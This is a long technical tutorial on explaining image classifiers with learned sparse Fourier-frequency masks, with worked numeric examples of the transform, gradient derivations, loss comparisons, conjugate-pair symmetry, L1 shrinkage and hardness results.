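# Learned Sparse Frequency Masks for Explaining Image Classifiers

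## Image frequencies and the idea of an explanation mask

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as "goldfish" or "school bus". Most current classifiers are neural networks with millions of internal weights, and nobody can tell from those weights which properties of an image led to a particular answer. A learned sparse frequency mask is one tool for identifying those properties. It treats the image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradients of light to fine ripples, and gives each wave a weight between 0 and 1. An optimisation procedure then pushes as many of these mask weights as it can to zero while preserving the classifier's prediction. The classifier's own weights stay fixed. The remaining waves may be the frequencies the classifier relies on.

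The method combines the Fourier transform, a standard signal-processing tool, with the optimised explanation mask. Fong and Vedaldi introduced this kind of mask, applied to pixels, in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017).

### The Fourier transform of an image

A greyscale image is a grid of brightness values. Take a single row of four pixels, (3, 1, 3, 1). The discrete Fourier transform rewrites a row of N pixels f(0), …, f(N−1) as N frequency coefficients:

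F(k) = Σₙ f(n) · e^(−2πikn/N)

Here k counts how many cycles a wave completes across the row. With N = 4 the exponential only ever equals 1, −i, −1 or i, so the sums are easy to do by hand:

- F(0) = 3 + 1 + 3 + 1 = 8
- F(1) = 3 − i − 3 + i = 0
- F(2) = 3 − 1 + 3 − 1 = 4
- F(3) = 3 + i − 3 − i = 0

The coefficients are (8, 0, 4, 0). The inverse transform flips the sign in the exponent and divides by N, so the 8 contributes a constant brightness of 2 and the 4 contributes an alternation of plus and minus 1. Their sum is the original row, (3, 1, 3, 1). Lecture notes from Imperial College London also put the division in the inverse transform. MIT's *2D Fourier Transforms 2* (2025) puts it in the forward transform, which would make the coefficients (2, 0, 1, 0). The choice doesn't affect the mask, because a mask only multiplies coefficients.

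A frequency mask on this row is a list of four weights. The mask (1, 1, 0, 1) drops F(2) and leaves the flat row (2, 2, 2, 2). The mask (0, 0, 1, 0) keeps only F(2) and leaves (1, −1, 1, −1), which is the stripe pattern without its background brightness. A weight of 0.5 on F(2) would halve the contrast of the stripes, giving (2.5, 1.5, 2.5, 1.5). The stripe-only row has negative values, so a masked image may not look like anything a camera could produce.

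Coefficients are in general complex numbers. The magnitude of a coefficient gives the strength of the wave, and its angle, called the phase, gives the wave's position. For example, the row (3, 2, 1, 2) has coefficients (8, 2, 0, 2). Shifting this row one pixel to the right gives (2, 3, 2, 1), which has coefficients (8, −2i, 0, 2i). The shift changes the phases but leaves the magnitudes the same.

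In the shifted row, F(1) and F(3) are −2i and 2i, which are complex conjugates. Coefficients form such pairs in every real image because pixel brightnesses have no imaginary part, so the imaginary parts of the two coefficients must cancel. Together, the pair makes one real wave. If a mask kept −2i and dropped 2i, two of the four pixels would have imaginary brightness. Software usually discards the imaginary part, which leaves the wave at half its strength, exactly as if both coefficients had received a weight of 0.5. *Family Matters* (Doloriel, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which uses random masks for a different purpose, avoids this problem by always zeroing coefficients in pairs. In an image of H by W pixels, it zeroes the coefficient at (u, v) together with the one at (−u mod H, −v mod W).

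For a whole image of M by N pixels the formula has two frequencies, u and v, one for each axis:

F(u, v) = Σₓ Σᵧ f(x, y) · e^(−2πi(ux/M + vy/N))

In practice, a computer transforms every row of the image and then every column of the result. Each conjugate pair now represents a two-dimensional wave, which has a direction as well as a frequency, phase and amplitude. *Fourier Image Analysis*, a chapter section from a signal-processing textbook, compares these to waves on the ocean. When both sides of the image have even length, four coefficients are paired with themselves, including F(0, 0), which carries the mean brightness. A 256 × 256 image therefore has 65,536 coefficients but only 32,770 weights that a mask can usefully set. Plots of a spectrum or a mask normally put zero frequency at the centre, so distance from the centre shows the frequency and the angle shows the direction of the wave.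 Low frequencies carry slow changes such as shading and smooth surfaces, and high frequencies carry rapid ones such as edges and fine texture.

Phase strongly affects how an image looks. MIT's lecture combines the magnitudes from a photograph of a mandrill with the phases from a photograph of a boat, and the viewer sees the boat. An edge exists only where many waves line up, so shifting even one of them can visibly damage it. A frequency mask with weights between 0 and 1 shrinks magnitudes but does not change the phases of the remaining waves. The mask may still damage edges, because an edge also needs all of its waves.

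### Why low frequencies hold most of the energy

The energy of a coefficient is its squared magnitude, and in photographs of ordinary scenes it falls steeply as frequency rises. According to Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, Ruderman and Bialek photographed trees, rocks and a stream in a New Jersey park in the 1990s and found average power proportional to 1/k^1.81, where k is the spatial frequency. *On scale-invariant properties in natural images and their simulations* (2022) reports an exponent close to 2 for 12,000 patches from another photograph collection. The exponent varies with the collection. Randono (2025), in *Cloud Diffusion Part 1*, fitted a value near 3 to small greyscale images from the STL10 dataset, after excluding the horizontal and vertical frequencies that image borders inflate.

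The power law arises from the way objects make up a scene. Neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object and have similar brightness, so most of an image changes slowly, with abrupt jumps only at the borders between objects. Ruderman reproduced the law by modelling a scene as overlapping cut-outs, each a single random shade of grey. The law appears if the apparent sizes of the cut-outs also follow a power law, which in real scenes comes from the mix of object sizes and distances.

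If the exponent is exactly 2, each doubling of frequency holds the same total energy, because it has four times as many coefficients as the doubling below it, each with a quarter of the power. A 256 × 256 image has seven doublings between 1 and 128 cycles. The lowest three contain about 200 of the roughly 51,000 coefficients in that range but three sevenths of the energy. A larger exponent concentrates the energy further in the low frequencies. A mask can therefore discard nearly all of an image's coefficients and keep much of its energy, but it may not keep the coefficients the classifier uses.

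### The classifier and its loss

The classifier's last step produces one raw score per class. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The prediction is the class with the highest probability. During training, a loss measures how bad an answer is. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class, so the loss is 0.05 when that probability is 0.95 and 0.60 when it is 0.55.

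The phrase "the classifier keeps its prediction" is ambiguous. If masking an image lowers the top class's probability from 0.95 to 0.55, the predicted label is the same but the loss is about twelve times larger. Mask methods therefore need a measure of distortion, meaning how far the output on the masked image differs from the output on the original. *Explaining Image Classifiers with Wavelets* (Hege, Kolek and Kutyniok, 2022) uses the distance between the two output vectors. Other methods compare losses or track one class's probability.

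### Keeping and deleting

Before 2017 most methods for showing where a classifier "looks" passed a signal backwards through the network and coloured each pixel by the result. Fong and Vedaldi objected that many of these heatmaps were heuristic and had no clear meaning. They proposed to edit the image and see what happens. Their mask m gives every pixel a weight between 0 and 1: at 1 the pixel stays, and at 0 a fill value replaces it, which could be a constant colour, random noise or a blurred copy of the surroundings. Write f_c for the classifier's probability for class c, and x_m for the image after masking. The problem comes in two versions:

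- Keep: minimise λ · ‖m‖₁ − f_c(x_m)
- Delete: minimise λ · ‖1 − m‖₁ + f_c(x_m)

‖m‖₁ is the sum of the mask's absolute values, and the penalty weight λ sets how much that sum counts. In the keep version, the sum increases with every pixel retained, so the optimiser searches for the smallest part of the image that still yields a high probability. In the delete version, it increases with every pixel removed, so the optimiser searches for the smallest removal that makes the probability collapse. The penalty is essential because, as Hege and colleagues point out, a mask of all ones preserves the output perfectly but explains nothing.

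The two versions can disagree. If a photograph shows two buses, either of which would be enough for the label "bus", the keep version can retain just one, while the delete version has to erase both. A keep mask therefore identifies sufficient evidence, but the pixels outside it may contain more evidence of the same kind. This is easy to forget with frequency masks, most of which are based on the keep version.

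The approach is attractive because anyone can check the result by making the edit. In one image labelled "chocolate sauce", the delete mask marked a spoon instead of the jar of sauce. Fong and Vedaldi then blurred each by hand and found that blurring the spoon lowered the score more, perhaps because the training photographs of chocolate sauce contain more spoons than jars. In an image of a truck, another method had highlighted the back bumper, but blurring the bumper raised the truck's probability from 0.717 to 0.850.

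### Why mask frequencies

A pixel mask shows only where the relevant parts of an image are. Practitioners also force the mask to be smooth, because an unregularised one tends to produce artefacts that mislead the network, and this makes it even coarser. Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*, note that the pattern a classifier needs often overlaps patterns it does not use, and a smooth mask has to keep or discard them together. *Assessment of the Reliablity of a Model's Decision by Generalizing Attribution* (2023) makes the more general criticism that highlighting an area does not show what the model detects there.

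Suppose a stripe detector scores the four-pixel row (3, 1, 3, 1) by the magnitude of F(2), which is 4. Replacing any one pixel with the row's average, 2, lowers the score to 3, so a heatmap over positions would be flat. A frequency mask would put all its weight on F(2), the one coefficient that determines the score.

In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) study real images of this kind, including tissue scans, textiles and ground surfaces. They observe that the information about the class lies in fine repetitive patterns across the whole image, not in a single object. They removed one narrow frequency band at a time from the test images and measured how much accuracy fell, using fixed bands instead of a learned mask and the cosine transform, a close relative of the Fourier transform. The networks depended mostly on a few of the lowest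 frequencies, which the researchers attribute to background features such as shading and camera effects. Training and testing new networks without those frequencies raised accuracy by up to 10%, so the finer patterns were better evidence. A heatmap over locations could not have separated shading from weave in a picture of cloth, because both occupy the same pixels.

The drawback of a frequency mask is that it needs many entries to isolate a localised feature. The row (4, 0, 0, 0), a single bright pixel, has coefficients (4, 4, 4, 4), so a frequency mask must keep all four to rebuild it, while a pixel mask needs only one entry. Objects with sharp outlines pose the same problem because edges contain a wide range of frequencies. *Fourier Image Analysis* even warns readers not to expect the transform to help them understand the information in images. That is too pessimistic for textiles and tissue,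 but it is a serious objection for a classifier that recognises a dog by its face. Doloriel and colleagues also point out that removing a frequency alters every pixel, whereas removing a patch leaves the other pixels intact. Wavelets, which are short waves confined to one part of the image, offer a compromise between the two.

### Faithfulness, sparsity and readability

Discussions of masks often run three properties together under the word "interpretable".

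Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the classifier uses. Fong and Vedaldi treat an explanation as a rule that predicts the classifier's response, and measure faithfulness by how often the rule is wrong. The natural tests for a mask are to check whether the prediction stays the same when only the marked parts are kept, and whether it changes when they are removed.

Sparsity is how few mask entries stay above zero, so one can compute it from the mask without running the classifier. For frequency masks, counting conjugate pairs makes sense, since a hundred nonzero entries amount to only about fifty waves.

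Readability is how easily a person can understand the explanation, and only people can judge it. Researchers often use sparsity as a proxy, assuming that a short explanation is easier to follow. Fong and Vedaldi made this link tentatively, writing that a simple explanation is "thus, hopefully, more interpretable".

That hope is doubtful for frequencies. A mask that keeps only the mean brightness is as sparse as a non-empty mask can be, and its uniform grey output is easy to interpret, but it will rarely preserve a prediction. Karantzas, Besier and colleagues (2022) found the opposite failure in *Understanding robustness and generalization of artificial neural networks through Fourier masks*, where they trained masks on the Fourier coefficients of single images. The masks were very sparse and the network kept its predictions, but the filtered images looked like patches of texture, and a person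 could not recognise the original object in them.

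## How a frequency mask is trained

Ideally, every weight in a frequency mask would be exactly 0 or 1, and the mask would be the best one with, say, 500 ones. But a 256 × 256 image has 32,770 independent weights, so there are 2^32,770 possible on/off masks, far too many to try. In *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers*, Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) state the general problem as minimising the distortion while capping the number of parts kept, where the parts can be Fourier waves or any others that sum to the image. They then make the problem easier by allowing weights between 0 and 1 and replacing the cap with an L1 penalty. Gradient descent finds an approximate solution by repeatedly adjusting every weight slightly to reduce the distortion plus the penalty.

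### The training loop

The procedure for one image x with label y fits in a few lines. FFT stands for fast Fourier transform, the standard algorithm for computing the coefficients.

```
freeze the classifier
X = FFT(x)
m = array of ones
repeat:
    x_m  = real part of inverse FFT(m * X)
    cost = distortion(classifier(x_m), classifier(x), y)
           + lambda * sum(|m|)
    g    = gradient of cost with respect to m
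    m    = m - step * g, clipped to [0, 1]
return m
```

Backpropagation computes the gradient by working backwards from the loss through the classifier to the pixels, then through the inverse transform to the mask. Unlike in ordinary training, the classifier's weights must stay fixed. If they adapted to masked images, the mask would describe a different classifier from the original. Many networks also contain batch-normalisation layers, which keep running averages of the signals that pass through them, and dropout layers, which set units to zero at random. Both need to be in evaluation mode, or the same mask will give different outputs at different steps.

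Karantzas and colleagues build the mask as an extra layer in front of a trained network, with the mask entries as the layer's only weights. Standard software can then train it like any other layer.

### Matching the loss or minimising it

The line that computes the cost hides the most important decision. Write L(x) for the classifier's cross-entropy on the original image and L(x_m) for its cross-entropy on the masked one. Karantzas and colleagues want the two to be equal, so for a single image they minimise

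exp([L(x_m) − L(x)]²) + λ · ‖m‖₁

For a set of images they add up the exponentials and count the penalty once. The alternative is to drop the comparison with the original image and minimise the cross-entropy itself:

L(x_m) + λ · ‖m‖₁

The first terms of the two costs behave quite differently:

| Label's probability, original → masked | exp of squared change in loss | Cross-entropy on masked image |
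|---|---|---|
| 0.95 → 0.95 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 0.95 → 0.55 | 1.35 | 0.60 |
| 0.95 → 0.05 | about 5,800 | 3.00 |
| 0.55 → 0.55 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 0.55 → 0.95 | 1.35 | 0.05 |

If masking raises the probability from 0.55 to 0.95, the matching cost goes up, just as it would for a fall from 0.95 to 0.55, but the cross-entropy cost goes down. Such gains are easy to find, as with the truck whose probability rose when Fong and Vedaldi blurred its bumper. When a classifier is only 55% sure of "bus", some frequencies in the image probably counted against that label. Cross-entropy training can delete those frequencies and lower both terms of its cost at once. The resulting mask shows which frequencies support the label, which may be what the user wants to know, but it does not explain why the classifier was only 55% sure.

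The two objectives differ more when the classifier gets an image wrong. Suppose it gives a photograph of a dog a probability of 0.02 for "dog". With "dog" as the label, the matching objective favors a small set of frequencies that reproduces the mistake, whereas cross-entropy favors a set that corrects it. Using the predicted class as the label removes this problem. Karantzas and colleagues avoid it by training their per-image masks only on correctly classified images.

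Matching the original loss does not guarantee the same prediction, because the loss depends only on the label's probability. Suppose the label is the first of three classes, and the mask changes their probabilities from 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 to 0.40, 0.60 and 0. The loss stays the same, but the predicted class changes from the first to the second. This can't happen when the label's probability stays above one half.

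The exponential also penalizes small changes in the loss very little and large ones very heavily. Karantzas and colleagues used 1,934 images to train their masks. If a mask changed nothing, these images would together contribute 1,934 to the sum, while a single image whose probability fell from 0.95 to 0.05 would contribute three times that. A few badly affected images can therefore dominate the training of a dataset mask. In 32-bit arithmetic, the exponential overflows once the loss has changed by about 9.4, which means that the label's probability has dropped to roughly one twelve-thousandth of its original value.

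Another measure is the class probability itself, which Kolek and colleagues maximise in a method based on shearlets, elongated relatives of wavelets that represent edges efficiently. Like cross-entropy, this measure favours a mask that raises confidence. When the probability is close to zero, however, its gradient nearly vanishes while that of cross-entropy stays strong, so training with it has trouble recovering a prediction that the mask has already lost.

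Kolek and colleagues compared three measures of change in the classifier's output for their wavelet method. The first was the squared change in the predicted label's probability. The other two cover all classes. They were the distance between the output vectors and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The choice had no significant effect on their explanations. All three measures penalise a rise in confidence as well as a fall, so the comparison does not show whether cross-entropy would have given the same masks.

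### The gradient for one mask entry

Both objectives rely on the same quantity, the rate at which the loss changes with a single mask weight. In one dimension it has a simple form. Let x(n) be the pixels of a row of length N, X(k) its frequency coefficients and m(k) the mask weights. With Re for "real part of", the masked row is

x_m(n) = Re[(1/N) Σₖ m(k) X(k) e^(2πikn/N)]

Backpropagation through the classifier supplies g(n), the rate at which the loss changes with pixel n of the masked row. The weight m(k) affects every pixel, so the chain rule adds up its effects:

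∂L/∂m(k) = Σₙ g(n) · (1/N) Re[X(k) e^(2πikn/N)]

Since g(n) is real, it can move inside the brackets:

∂L/∂m(k) = (1/N) Re[X(k) · Σₙ g(n) e^(2πikn/N)]

The remaining sum is the Fourier transform of g with the sign of the exponent flipped. For a real g that is the complex conjugate of its spectrum G(k), so

∂L/∂m(k) = (1/N) Re[X(k) · conj G(k)]

X(k) describes the wave at frequency k in the image, and G(k) describes how the classifier's loss responds to a change at that frequency. The gradient is |X(k)| · |G(k)| · cos(θ) / N, where θ is the phase difference between X(k) and G(k). It is large only if the wave is strong, the classifier is sensitive to it, and the wave lines up with the pattern the classifier responds to. If the wave is a quarter of a cycle out of phase with that pattern, the gradient is zero, however strong the wave is.

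The L1 penalty contributes a gradient of λ to every positive weight, regardless of the wave's strength. For example, the row (3, 1, 3, 1) has coefficients (8, 0, 4, 0), and a toy classifier scores it by the brightness of the first pixel. The pixel gradient of the score is (1, 0, 0, 0) and its spectrum is (1, 1, 1, 1), so the classifier is equally sensitive to all four frequencies. The formula gives mask gradients of 2, 0, 1 and 0. Training maximises the score minus λ times the sum of the mask. With λ = 1.5, the weight on the mean brightness stays at 1 because its gradient of 2 exceeds the penalty, and the weight on the stripes falls to 0 because its gradient is only 1. The mask keeps the brightness and drops the stripes only because the brightness coefficient is twice as large.

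The four gradients in this example add up to 3, which is also the sum of each pixel times its own gradient. The two sums are equal for any real image when all the mask weights are 1. So before any masking, a frequency mask has the same total as a heatmap that multiplies pixels by their gradients, but spreads it over waves instead of pixels.

In photographs the imbalance between strong and weak coefficients is much larger. If power at frequency k falls as 1/k², magnitude falls as 1/k, and a wave of 64 cycles typically has 1/32 the magnitude of a wave of 2 cycles. At the same alignment, the two have equal gradients only if the classifier is 32 times as sensitive to the finer wave. A mask concentrated at low frequencies may therefore reflect the larger magnitudes of those frequencies in photographs as much as the classifier's sensitivity to them.

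It is reasonable for the gradient to favour strong coefficients when the question is which content of this image mattered, which is what a mask is supposed to show, because removing a strong wave changes the image more. For the question of which frequencies the classifier is sensitive to, G(k) alone is the better measure. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) uses this measure, averaging the pixel gradient over the three colour channels and taking its Fourier transform. Alternatively, the penalty on each weight can be made proportional to |X(k)|, which cancels the advantage of strong coefficients in the gradient.

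Changing the optimiser does not remove the imbalance. Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, so weights on strong and weak coefficients move at similar speeds. But the gradient that Adam rescales already combines the loss and the penalty, so a weight still falls if the penalty contributes more than the loss.

For the matching objective, the loss gradient also carries a factor. With Δ for the change in loss, the first term of the cost has the gradient

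2Δ · exp(Δ²) · ∂L/∂m(k)

This factor is the same for every weight, so for a single image it scales the whole pattern without changing the relative sizes of its entries. It is zero when Δ is zero, as it is for a mask of all ones. Only the penalty acts there, so the first step lowers every weight equally, which reduces the contrast of the image. Training begins to select between frequencies once the loss has changed. A non-empty mask trained on one image never preserves the loss exactly, because when Δ is zero, lowering the weights still reduces the penalty and therefore the training objective.

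The loop recomputes G at every step because the gradient of one weight depends on which other waves are present. Computing these gradients once, ranking the frequencies and cutting off the list therefore fails. Karantzas and colleagues illustrate this dependence with a signal made of two cosines. Squaring the signal, a simple stand-in for the nonlinear steps in a network, creates waves at twice each frequency and at their sum and difference. If the cosines have 10 and 12 cycles, the squared signal contains waves of 2, 20, 22 and 24 cycles. If a later layer responds to the 2-cycle wave, that response depends on both original waves, and once the mask removes one, the other no longer contributes to it.

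### Conjugate pairs and the real part

A mask has separate weights for the two members of a conjugate pair, X(k) and X(−k), but taking the real part makes half of that freedom meaningless. At pixel n, write X(k) e^(2πikn/N) = a + ib. The partner contributes a − ib, so the masked pair adds up to

m(k)(a + ib) + m(−k)(a − ib) = [m(k) + m(−k)] a + i [m(k) − m(−k)] b

The real part contains only the sum of the two weights, and their difference appears only in the imaginary part, which the algorithm discards.

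For example, the row (3, 2, 1, 2) has coefficients (8, 2, 0, 2). Consider three masks that keep the mean brightness at full weight and give the pair F(1) and F(3) the weights (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1). All three produce the row (2.5, 2, 1.5, 2) and have the same L1 penalty. The uneven masks appear sparser because they have fewer nonzero entries, but the classifier receives exactly the same image.

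The gradients of the two weights are equal as well. Replacing k by −k conjugates both X and G, so it conjugates X(k) · conj G(k) and leaves its real part unchanged. If the two weights start equal, they receive the same gradients from the loss and the penalty, so they take the same steps and stay equal throughout training. This also holds with Adam, because the two weights have identical gradient histories, and with clipping. In two dimensions, the argument applies to the weights at (u, v) and (−u, −v).

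Random initialization breaks the symmetry between the two weights in a pair. If they start at 0.9 and 0.3, plain gradient descent keeps the gap at 0.6 until one weight reaches 0 or 1. The finished mask can then look lopsided, and a reader might wrongly see a preference for one side of the spectrum. Replacing both weights with their average before counting or plotting fixes this without changing the masked image or the penalty.

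One can also train a single weight per pair. Many software libraries have a Fourier transform for real images that stores only about half the spectrum. If the mask covers only this half, the penalty counts most pairs once instead of twice. The same λ then penalizes those pairs half as much, so values of λ from the two kinds of implementation are not comparable.

### Design choices

Karantzas and colleagues define their mask as a real-valued matrix of weights and do not state any bounds on them. Without bounds, a weight can be above 1, which amplifies a wave, or negative, which turns its peaks into troughs. The masked image can then contain patterns that the original did not. Their paper also uses a complementary mask that restores every frequency whose weight is below 10⁻⁸, so a frequency with weight −0.5 would pass through both masks. Both papers by Kolek and colleagues restrict the weights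 to values from 0 to 1.

Clipping the weights after each step keeps them within their bounds and produces exact zeros. A removed frequency can still return, because the gradient does not contain m(k) as a factor and so can be nonzero when the weight is zero. The usual alternative is to pass an unrestricted number through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1. A sigmoid never reaches zero, so counting the remaining frequencies requires choosing a cut-off. It also multiplies the gradient by m(1 − m), so weights near 0 or 1 hardly change.

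In the shearlet method, Kolek and colleagues start with every mask weight at one and use Adam with a step size of 0.1, so a weight with a steady gradient pushing it down can reach zero in about ten steps. Karantzas and colleagues give no starting value. All ones is a sensible default for a keep mask because the prediction is initially intact and the two weights in each conjugate pair start equal. A mask of all zeros starts from a blank image, where the gradients reflect the classifier's response to uniform grey, and the matching objective may start with a very large loss. A mask of 0.5 everywhere starts from the original image at half contrast.

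**Colour.** Karantzas and colleagues convert their images to greyscale for simplicity but note that the method works with any number of channels. For a colour image, all three channels can share one mask or each can have its own. Kolek and colleagues describe sharing as a way to reduce the number of mask entries. A shared weight receives the sum of the three channels' gradients, so a wave that supports the label in red and counts against it in blue may appear irrelevant. Separate masks can distinguish these effects, but a 256 × 256 image then has 98,310 independent weights instead of 32,770. Separate masks can also change colours, because keeping a wave only in the red channel tints it red.

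Karantzas and colleagues train their masks on validation images, which were not used to fit the classifier's weights, because they want to find the frequencies that allow it to generalise. A classifier may have partly memorised its training images, and a mask trained on them could pick out frequencies that only help it recognise those particular pictures. The mask is still fitted to the validation images, so testing whether a dataset mask also works on new images requires a third set. Karantzas and colleagues describe only two sets, with 4,710 images for training the classifier and 1,934 for validation.

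Multiplying a coefficient by zero replaces it with a fill value of zero. For the mean-brightness coefficient, F(0), the meaning of zero depends on preprocessing. Karantzas and colleagues centre their images using the mean and standard deviation of the training set, so removing F(0) gives an image the average brightness of that set instead of making it black. This preprocessing doesn't affect the other frequencies, because rescaling the pixels divides X(k) and multiplies G(k) by the same number, leaving their product unchanged.

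With a nonzero fill V(k), the masked coefficient becomes m(k)X(k) + [1 − m(k)]V(k), and the gradient becomes

(1/N) Re[(X(k) − V(k)) · conj G(k)]

The effect of a mask weight now depends on the difference between the coefficient and its replacement. Kolek and colleagues draw the replacements from random noise and minimise the average distortion over many draws. They match the noise to the mean and spread of the coefficients at each wavelet scale. For a Fourier mask, the closest equivalent would be a separate noise level for each ring of frequencies. The noise should also have conjugate pairs, as the transform of a real-valued noise image does. Otherwise the two weights of a pair receive different gradients and the symmetry argument fails.

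Kolek and colleagues reject generated content as a fill in both papers. In the earlier one, they describe a hypothetical generator that paints in a car whenever it detects a traffic light. A mask could then delete the car without penalty, and nobody could tell whether the car was unimportant to the classifier or just easy for the generator to predict.

Karantzas and colleagues train masks for single images, classes and whole datasets with the same algorithm, changing only the penalty weight and the images whose losses are summed. With several images, the gradient of a mask entry is the sum of the gradients from each image, so these may cancel out if a frequency helps on half of the images and harms on the other half. A dataset mask is best read as one filter under which the classifier still works across the whole dataset, and it may not describe any single decision well.

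Averaging over images still makes more sense for frequencies than for pixels. If the same object appears on the left in one photograph and on the right in another, a pixel mask has to keep both places. If the classifier's answer does not depend on position, and we ignore effects at the image border, the shift rotates the phases of X(k) and G(k) by the same angle. This angle cancels in X(k) · conj G(k), so both photographs push the frequency mask in the same direction. Changes in size and orientation do not cancel. Doubling the size of a striped object halves the frequency of its stripes, and rotating the object changes the direction of its waves. A class whose members vary in distance and angle will therefore spread its evidence over many coefficients, even if every image contains the same pattern.

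## What the L1 penalty does and how its weight is set

The penalty weight λ largely decides how many frequencies a mask keeps, and no formula gives the right value in advance. It stands in for the cap on the number of frequencies that the ideal on/off mask would obey. Mathematicians write the number of nonzero entries as ‖m‖₀ and call the capped version an L0 problem. With a cap of 500 it reads:

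minimise D(m) subject to m_k ∈ {0, 1} and ‖m‖₀ ≤ 500

Here D(m) is the distortion, or whatever loss takes its place.

### Why the L0 problem is hard

A large number of candidates doesn't by itself make a problem hard. A computer can sort 5,000 names in milliseconds, despite the enormous number of possible orderings. But Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) proved in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* that finding the best mask has no comparable shortcut in general. Their best mask keeps the smallest set of inputs that holds the distortion below a limit when random values replace all the others.

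Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, study circuits with on/off inputs and a yes/no output, which neural networks of moderate size can reproduce. They ask whether some set of k inputs fixes the answer with probability at least δ while the rest vary at random. They prove that for any δ from one half up to, but not including, 1, this problem is complete for the class NP^PP, meaning that it is as hard as any problem in the class. They attribute the NP part to the search through all subsets of inputs, and the PP part to checking a single subset, which requires computing what share of the ways to fill in the remaining inputs leave the answer unchanged. Random sampling makes the check manageable if one accepts mistakes when that share is close to δ, but the search remains hard.

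A frequency mask with a fill value of zero avoids the checking problem, because one run of the classifier gives the distortion, but one still has to search for a small set of frequencies to keep. Suppose every input of a circuit is on. Keeping some inputs and setting the rest to zero chooses an on/off setting for the circuit. A fast method for finding a small set that still yields "yes" would therefore also solve satisfiability, the standard hard problem of finding a setting that makes a logical formula true. Masking frequencies instead of pixels is no easier in general, since the first layer of a network can compute a Fourier transform.

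Approximating the smallest set is also hard. Keeping all d inputs gives a set at most d times larger than necessary. Macdonald and colleagues showed that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee much better than this. Such an algorithm cannot guarantee a factor of d^(1−α) for any α between 0 and 1. For the 32,770 independent weights of a 256 × 256 image and α = 0.1, that factor is about 11,600, although the theorem concerns growth in d and not any one size.

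These are worst-case results, and the proofs rely on circuits built for the purpose. A classifier trained on photographs may be much easier to explain. The theorems are a good reason to use a heuristic such as gradient descent, but they don't show how far its masks are from the best ones.

### From counting entries to adding them up

The L0 problem is unsuitable for gradient descent even when weights can take any value between 0 and 1, because the number of nonzero weights has a gradient of zero everywhere except at the jump where a weight reaches zero. For example, lowering a weight from 0.8 to 0.7 leaves the count unchanged. The L1 sum equals the count for an on/off mask, and between 0 and 1 it has a constant slope that gradient descent can follow.

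The constant slope also produces exact zeros, because the L1 penalty pulls a weight of 0.001 toward zero as hard as a weight of 1. A penalty on the squared weights has a slope proportional to the weight, so its pull fades as the weight shrinks, and a wave with even a slight benefit keeps a small positive weight.

To see when a weight ends up at zero, write b_k for the benefit of frequency k, the rate at which the distortion falls as m_k rises:

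b_k = −∂D/∂m_k

Changing m_k by a small amount t changes the total cost by about t(λ − b_k). At a minimum, no permitted change can lower the cost. A weight at 0 can only go up, a weight at 1 can only go down, and a weight in between can go either way. So at the finished mask:

- if m_k = 0, then b_k ≤ λ
- if 0 < m_k < 1, then b_k = λ
- if m_k = 1, then b_k ≥ λ

λ is therefore a price per unit of mask weight. A frequency stays out if raising its weight would cut the loss by less than λ per unit, and it stays in at full weight if the cut is larger than λ. The benefits in these conditions are those at the finished mask, which can be very different from the benefits on the original image.

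### A worked example of shrinkage

Take four waves that contribute to the loss independently:

D(m) = ½ Σₖ a_k(1 − m_k)², with a = (2, 0.5, 0.1, 0.02)

The loss is 0 with a full mask and 1.31 with an empty one. The benefit of wave k is a_k(1 − m_k), which is at most a_k. If a_k is no greater than λ, the weight is zero. Otherwise the weight settles where a_k(1 − m_k) = λ. Both cases fit into one formula:

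m_k = max(0, 1 − λ/a_k)

| λ | Mask | Loss | Loss with surviving weights reset to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | (0.975, 0.9, 0.5, 0) | 0.026 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | (0.9, 0.6, 0, 0) | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| 1 | (0.5, 0, 0, 0) | 0.56 | 0.31 |

The last column shows the loss caused by removing waves. The difference between the last two columns is the loss caused by shrinkage, the reduction in the weights of the waves that remain. Shrinkage accounts for about 60% of the loss at λ = 0.05 and about 45% at the two higher values. It happens because the penalty increases with every weight, so slightly lowering the weight of even a useful wave always reduces the penalty.

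Shrinkage makes the weights poor importance scores. At λ = 0.2, the first two waves have weights of 0.9 and 0.6, although the first matters four times as much. The first wave's weight ranges from 0.975 to 0.5 across the table, although the image and the loss function stay the same. A brighter spot in a plotted mask usually marks a more useful frequency, but the ratio of two spots' brightness means little.

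Shrinkage lowers the contrast of the waves that remain in an image, and it is worse when the classifier still works at low contrast. Scaling every weight from 1 to 0.5 halves the penalty without removing any frequency. If contrast had no effect on the classifier, the penalty could fall almost to zero while every frequency kept a tiny weight. A low L1 sum therefore doesn't prove that the mask is sparse, and checking sparsity also requires counting the nonzero weights.

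The usual remedy is to use the L1 penalty only to select frequencies, then set the surviving weights to 1 and run the classifier again. In the example, this always reduces the loss because the waves are independent and each one helps. It may not reduce the loss in a real classifier, where some waves may help most at partial strength or interfere with each other at full strength.

### When waves work only together

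Independence also guarantees that only one mask in the example satisfies the conditions. Real networks combine waves, as in the squared signal that Karantzas and colleagues used to show how two cosines create a new frequency. A simple loss for two waves that are useful only as a pair is

D(m) = 1 − m₁m₂

The benefit of each wave equals the weight of the other. At the full mask (1, 1) both benefits are 1, so the mask satisfies the conditions for any λ up to 1. At the empty mask (0, 0) both benefits are 0, so it satisfies them too. With λ = 0.8, gradient descent that starts from all ones keeps both waves, even though the loss is 1.6 at the full mask and 1 at the empty mask. With λ = 0.3, the full mask is better, with a loss of 0.6 against 1, but gradient descent that starts from all zeros never reaches it.

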